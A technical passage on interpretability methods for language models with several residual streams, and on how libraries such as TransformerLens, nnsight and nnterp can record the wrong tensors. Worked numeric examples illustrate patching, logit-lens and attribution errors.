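Trained mixers may stay near the identity more because they were initialized there than because near-identity mixing is useful. *cmHC* (2026) initialized the mixers near a permutation matrix that reorders the streams at each step, and the average mixer stayed near that permutation. Content written to stream 2 can then be in stream 0 one sublayer later, so following stream 2 through the network would not mean following the same content.

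Stream numbers also have no fixed meaning across training runs, because relabelling the streams and their weights doesn't change the model's function, and ordinary mHC starts with identical streams. Alimaskina and colleagues reduced the dominance by multiplying each initial copy of the embedding by its own learned scales, which also lowered perplexity from 26.22 to 25.65 in the smaller model.

Zhao and colleagues found that a typical sublayer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash effectively used about two streams, and that the dominant stream changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 were the main source for 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half, and streams 2 and 3 were the main source for 36 of the 42 in the second. In 38.4% of sublayers, the stream with the largest read weight differed from the one with the largest write weight.

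Replacing the mixers in layers 22–42 with the identity raised perplexity by only 1.9%, compared with 41% for layers 0–21. Fixing each early mixer at its average over many tokens raised perplexity by 0.2%. An analysis of the early layers could therefore use average mixers as a reasonable first approximation, although a small average increase in loss does not guarantee accurate attribution to components on a particular prompt.

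Ignoring the late mixers because they are "near-identity" would be riskier. Their mean absolute difference from the identity was 0.009 per entry, so about 1.8% of a stream's content moves to other streams at each sublayer. If the movement were evenly spread and no content returned, a stream would keep only about 47% of its original content after 42 sublayers.

In the fine-tuning study, Oldenburg and colleagues added mHC to OLMo-2-1B and trained only the connections, keeping the original weights frozen. They then removed one stream at a time on prompts testing grammar, capitals, names and common phrases. The most important stream varied with the prompt, and they reported "limited evidence of a dominant stream". A logit lens on each stream showed no specialization on high-confidence completions.

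This does not contradict the results from pretraining. In most of their variants, the read weights initially selected each stream in turn at successive sublayers, which spread reading evenly. The frozen layers had also learned to work with a single stream. Either fact could prevent the feedback that Alimaskina and colleagues propose, in which a slightly favoured stream grows, contributes more to later reads and receives more writes.

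The fine-tuning results on mixing did match those from the smaller models. Fixing every mixer to the identity lowered test loss from 1.35 to 1.33 with four streams and from 1.32 to 1.27 with sixteen.

How much the streams differ also depends on which ones the output reads. In the search models from Agarwal and colleagues, all streams stayed highly similar when both heads averaged all of them. When the heads read separate groups, the groups diverged, but only in the final layers. Fixing the mixers to the identity kept the benefit of separate groups and would also make each group's total an exact sum of scaled writes.

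### Lenses, probes and patches with several streams

A method designed for one stream has to select or combine streams before it can run, and the choice changes the result. After attention in the two-stream example, stream A is (3, 4) and stream B is (1, 0). For this same state, a logit lens gives 7 on stream A, 1 on stream B, 4 on their average and 2.5 with the weighted readout.

To estimate what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate point, the lens should pass all the streams through the model's own readout. DeepSeek-V4's readout computes its weights from the streams, so the lens can either compute new weights from the intermediate streams or reuse those from the final layer. Computing new weights treats the intermediate state as if it were final, while reusing the final weights measures how much of the eventual readout is already present. A lens on one stream shows only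 that stream's content, which the model may never read alone.

If a probe on one stream fails, the information may be in another. A probe on the average of the streams can also fail, because different sets of streams can have the same average but give different inputs to a later sublayer that reads mostly one stream. Training the probe on all the streams together avoids both problems but gives it n times as many inputs, so a comparison with a single-stream probe should control for probe size. Probing the vector that a particular component reads, H_pre X_l, tests what information that component could use.

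Patching one stream leaves the original information in the others. Suppose attention writes nothing on a second prompt, so both streams stay at (1, 0). Replacing stream B's post-attention value with the one from that prompt has no effect, because B was already (1, 0), and a researcher might conclude that attention did not matter. Patching stream A in the same way removes attention's write completely and, with an averaging readout and the other weights held fixed, lowers the logit from 6 to 1. Patching all the streams together corresponds to an ordinary residual-stream patch, while patching them separately tests which streams contain the information.

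In a dynamic mHC model, patching one stream can also change how the model uses the others, because the later read, write and mixing weights depend on all the streams. If the readout weights in the example changed from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.5 each, the logit would fall from 6.25 to 6 even if every component's output stayed the same.

Freezing the mixing matrices, as Peng and colleagues did, removes the part of a patch's effect that comes from changing those matrices, much as freezing expert selection does in a mixture-of-experts layer. The result shows how much a stream's content matters along the original routes. If it differs from the result when the model recomputes every weight, the patch worked partly by changing the routes. Freezing the read weights, write weights and mixers separately shows which of them were responsible.

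## Errors introduced by interpretability libraries

Most researchers use a library instead of writing their own hooks. The library gives components the same names in every model, so a script written for GPT-2 also runs on Llama. It maps each name to a tensor, and a wrong mapping gives wrong results even when the researcher understands the model's design.

### Reimplementing a model or wrapping it

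One kind of library reimplements the model. Its developers write a general transformer with hooks in fixed places, then load each model's published weights into it. TransformerLens worked this way until version 3, through a class called HookedTransformer. Each hook has a clear meaning because the same developers wrote the code around it. But the new code may compute something different from the original, a problem that Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, calls numerical mismatch.

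A reimplementation can differ from the original model only by rounding, but it can also use the wrong equation. When contributors added OLMo 2 to TransformerLens, they described one of their changes as "Fix: Olmo2 uses normalization after the attention/mlp". An earlier draft had apparently put the norms somewhere else.

The other kind of library wraps the original code. nnsight does this for any PyTorch model, including those in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Wrapping doesn't change what the model computes, but module names and output formats vary between models. For example, GPT-2's blocks are at `transformer.h`, and Llama's are at `model.layers`. The typical error is therefore to record the wrong tensor. Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin wrapper around nnsight, to give these modules standard names.

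Wrapping doesn't always avoid numerical mismatch. Fast attention code never stores the full table of attention weights, so nnterp has to load a slower implementation when a researcher wants to read them. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* describes a wrapper for models that use ALiBi, which adjusts attention scores according to the distance between tokens. The wrapper recomputes attention so it can place a hook at each stage, and code like this can have both kinds of error.

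### When blocks stopped returning tuples

Blocks in the Transformers library used to return a tuple, with the residual stream as the first item and optional extras, such as attention weights, after it. From version 4.54, released in July 2025, Llama and Qwen blocks return the stream as a tensor instead. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

Hugging Face's release notes, *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, describe moving the code that handles these extras out of the models, which is probably why the tuple disappeared. None of the six breaking changes they list concerns what a block returns.

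Old scripts used `out[0]` to get the stream from the tuple. The same expression also works on a tensor, but there it selects the first prompt in the batch. The tensor's three dimensions are prompts, tokens and coordinates, all numbered from zero:

| Expression | If `out` is a tuple | If `out` is a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `out[0]` | All prompts | The first prompt |
| `out[0][:, 1]` | Token 1 of every prompt | Coordinate 1 at every token of the first prompt |
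| `out[0][0, -1]` | The vector at the first prompt's last token | The last coordinate at the first prompt's first token |
| `out[0][:, -1, :]` | The last token of every prompt | An error |

Only the last expression raises an error. The second can turn a patch on one token into a patch on one coordinate. Suppose a researcher patches token 1 after the last block of a model with a two-dimensional stream. The prompt has three tokens, the output direction is (1, 1), and there is no final norm. The script saves `out[0][:, 1]` from a second prompt and writes it into the same place in the first:

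```
                     token 0    token 1    token 2    logit at token 2
first prompt         (1, 0)     (2, 2)     (5, 1)     6
second prompt        (1, 0)     (3, 1)     (4, 3)     7
patch, tuple         (1, 0)     (3, 1)     (5, 1)     6
patch, tensor        (1, 0)     (2, 1)     (5, 3)     8
```

The correct patch can't affect the logit at token 2, because no attention layer follows the patch. After the change to tensors, the script replaces the second coordinate at all three tokens, and the logit rises to 8. The researcher would conclude that token 1 matters. The script raises no error, because the saved values and the slot they go into both contain three numbers.

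A test on a single prompt can also miss the problem. A steering script that runs `out[0][:] += v` adds v at every token of every prompt if `out` is a tuple, but only at the tokens of the first prompt if `out` is a tensor. The two are the same when there is only one prompt, but in a batch of eight, seven prompts would go unsteered and the average effect would be about an eighth of its true size.

Dumas reports that nnterp's automatic tests caught the change on the first day. The paper doesn't specify which test failed, but a shape check would be enough, since `out[0]` now has two dimensions instead of three. nnterp's expression for a block's output, `layers_output[i]`, returns the stream both before and after the change.

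Researchers who use nnsight directly still need to know each module's output format. According to the package description for nnsight 0.8.4 (November 2026), a GPT-2 block outputs a plain tensor, while some modules, such as attention, return a tuple. The correct expression for accessing the output therefore differs between a block and its attention module.

### What nnterp's tests can detect

When nnterp loads a model, it tests four things:

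- Module outputs have the expected shapes.
- Attention weights sum to 1.
- Interventions change the model's output.
- Skipping layers preserves causality.

nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* adds that the first test expects block outputs with dimensions for prompts, tokens and stream width. If the researcher has asked for attention weights, nnterp also checks that changing them changes the output. These tests are good at finding a misidentified module or a hook on a tensor that the model never uses. But none of them compares a component's recorded output with the change in the residual stream, so most of the departures described in earlier sections would pass:

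| Departure | Why the tests would pass |
|---|---|
| A norm or multiplier acts after the hook | The recorded vector has the right shape, and changing it usually changes the logits |
| Attention and the MLP run in parallel | No test checks which state the MLP reads |
| The model adds image features between blocks | Every block's output has the right shape |
| A layer reuses another layer's keys and values | Its attention weights still sum to 1 |
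| Two prompts use different experts | No test compares the routing of two runs |

Gemma 2 is on Dumas's list of tested models, but nnterp's standard structure has names only for the attention and MLP modules in each block, not for the output norms. An expression such as `mlps_output[i]` would therefore normally return the MLP's output before the norm, as Vicidomini's misplaced hooks did.

The tests would probably reject a model with several residual streams, because its block outputs have an extra dimension. They could also reject a correct hook, for example in gpt-oss, where learned attention sinks make the attention weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. Dumas lists attention weights for gpt-oss as unfinished work but doesn't give a reason.

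Attention weights that pass the checks may still differ from the ones the head uses, because a model can change them after the hook. nnterp's documentation recommends printing the source code around the hook to check for this. It also suggests that if an untested architecture loads successfully, "it's probably working correctly". A successful load is reasonable evidence that the module names and shapes are correct, but poor evidence that the recorded vectors are writes to the residual stream.

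### New defaults in TransformerLens 3

TransformerLens switched from reimplementing models to wrapping them in April 2026. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) explains that every new architecture had required a lot of work, and that any difference from Hugging Face's version could cause bugs. The new class, TransformerBridge, keeps the Hugging Face code and uses an adapter for each architecture to connect its modules to standard hooks. It launched with support for 48 architectures.

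The new version also changed the weights a script loads. By default, HookedTransformer modified them in three ways when it loaded a model, while TransformerBridge leaves them as published. The TransformerLens migration guide warns that the change affects direct logit attribution.

The first modification folded each norm's gain into the weights that read from it. Old attribution scripts could therefore project writes directly onto a row of the output matrix, because the row already included the final norm's gain. With the published weights, the script has to apply the gain itself. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the final norm has a gain of (0.5, 2). The correct output direction is then (0.5, 2) instead of (1, 1):

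| Term | Write | Gain left out | Gain included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | (1, 2) | 3 | 4.5 |
| MLP | (3, −1) | 2 | −0.5 |
| Total | (5, 1) | 6 | 4.5 |

The table omits the division by ρ, which is the same for every term. Without the gain, the MLP appears to support the token when it opposes it. A reconstruction check still passes because the recorded writes add up to the stream. The error is in the output direction, so the researcher has to compare the attribution's total with the model's actual logit to detect it.

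The second modification removed the mean from every write. This doesn't change the output of a model with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean anyway. But if a script uses the published weights without subtracting the mean, each term is off by the write's mean times the sum of the output direction's entries.

The third modification centered the output matrix by subtracting the average row from every token's row. This shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, so probabilities and differences between tokens stay the same, but the terms that make up a single token's logit change. An old result and a new one can therefore give different values for a head's contribution to that logit, even though each set of terms adds up correctly.

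Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing. It also moves the value biases into the attention layer's output bias, a step that is not valid for models with learned sinks.

The same setting matters for saved probes and steering vectors. Removing the mean from every write changes the residual stream itself, so a probe trained under the old defaults can give shifted scores under the new ones. The probe will still run because the number of dimensions is the same.

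Users can stay with HookedTransformer throughout version 3, but they face a different risk because changes to its internals currently get little acceptance testing. TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that the developers have quarantined the acceptance tests until they can restore them, because of a problem in their testing system.

### One hook with two descriptions

In May 2026, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* listed `attn.hook_out` twice, once as attention's output (old name `hook_attn_out`) and once as the residual stream after attention (old name `hook_resid_mid`). One tensor can't be both, since in the two-dimensional example attention's output is (1, 2) and the stream after it is (2, 2).

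In the reference pages that TransformerLens generates from its code, `hook_attn_out` points to attention's output and `hook_resid_mid` points to the input of the MLP's norm. The old names meant the same locations in a sequential pre-norm block, so the mistake appears to be in the documentation and not in the code. A reader who followed the wrong entry and applied a logit lens to `attn.hook_out` would get 3 instead of 4 in the example.

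The documentation page is similarly ambiguous about norms because it lists the old names for the scale and the normalized vector as names for the same output. Anyone who needs ρ can recompute it from the norm's input instead of relying on the name.

Changing a script from old names to new ones can also change what it records, because an adapter can redirect an old name. In the TransformerLens reference page's example, `hook_attn_out` points to the output of a norm called `ln1_post`, while `attn.hook_out` still refers to the attention module. In a sandwich-norm model with this setting, the old name returns the vector attention adds to the residual stream, and the new name returns the vector before the norm. TransformerLens recommends the new names for new code, and the old and new names return the same tensor in its migration guide's example.

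Gemma 3n is another exception. According to TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.altup_block` module, `hook_in` carries all the model's streams, while `hook_resid_pre` gives only the active one. This difference is easier to notice because the tensors have different numbers of dimensions.

### Why matching logits are not enough

Library developers often test their work by comparing the final logits with those of the original model. For a reimplementation, this is a useful test of the whole computation, but it barely tests individual hooks. For example, the old TransformerLens defaults removed the mean from every write to the residual stream, which leaves a LayerNorm model's logits unchanged but changes the recorded stream.

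For a wrapper, matching logits are even weaker evidence that the hooks are in the right place. A hook that only records a tensor doesn't affect the computation, so the logits match wherever the hook is. In the earlier example of a model that halves its MLP's output, a hook placed before the halving records (6, −2) instead of (3, −1), but the logit is 6 in both cases.

Two translation models in one set of TransformerLens changes, M2M100 and Marian, use the same hook name for different quantities, even though the outputs match exactly. Both models multiply their token embeddings by the square root of the stream's width. M2M100 does this inside the embedding module, so its embedding hook records the scaled vector, while Marian's hook records the vector before scaling. For a stream with 1,024 dimensions, the scaled vector is 32 times as large. The developers knew about this difference and tested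 for it, but a researcher comparing the two models could easily miss it.

The same set of changes fixed a real error in the hooked attention code for models with compressed keys and values. These models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position, and a setting determines which coordinates rotate together. TransformerLens read the setting but never applied it. Comparing individual components showed a difference of about 0.005. The existing tests for DeepSeek models passed unchanged after the fix, so they had probably passed before it too, even though DeepSeek-V3 uses the affected setting by default.

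It helps to check that a test can fail. When the developers added FalconMamba, a state-space model with extra normalization inside its layers, they included a test that deliberately leaves this normalization out of the recomputed version. The error rose from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to more than 10⁻³, so the comparison could detect the missing step.

Researchers can test a hook by adding a small known vector to it and measuring the change in the stream. If the hook is on the MLP's write in a pre-norm model, adding (0.1, 0) should change the block's output by (0.1, 0), apart from rounding. If the model halves the vector after the hook, the change will be (0.05, 0). An output norm after the hook will usually change both the vector's length and direction. For attention in a sequential block, researchers need to measure the change at the input to the MLP's norm, because the block's output also includes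 the MLP's response to the added vector.

This test is stricter than nnterp's third one, which requires only that an intervention has some effect. It also catches hooks that record the right vector but fail to write a replacement back into the model, which a reconstruction check would miss.

### Comparing different tools

A researcher can also compare what two libraries record at the same point. Neuronpedia, an interpretability research platform, did a large comparison of this kind for its own library, interp-engine. The library has 34 standard hook points, including some for models with several residual streams (Lin, 2026, *Introducing*). It runs on vLLM by default, and Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

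Neuronpedia compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other interpretability libraries and of Transformers on more than 50 models. Lin writes that this uncovered multiple incorrect outputs in other libraries, which Neuronpedia helped fix. The announcement doesn't name the libraries, describe the errors, or specify how many of the 34 hook points the comparison covered. It is good evidence that such errors occur in tools people use, but it doesn't show which published results they affected. The validation scripts are public, so researchers can rerun them on the models and hook points they need.

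Agreement between tools is most informative when they run different implementations of the model. Two wrappers around the same Hugging Face code will both reproduce its mistakes. The Gemma 4 cache error described earlier would have affected every library that ran that code with the cache off, and each library's output would have matched the original code's output exactly. vLLM has its own model code, so comparing it with Transformers could expose this kind of error. Even then, two tools can agree on the wrong tensor if both record the MLP module's output in Gemma 2 and label it as the write to the residual stream.
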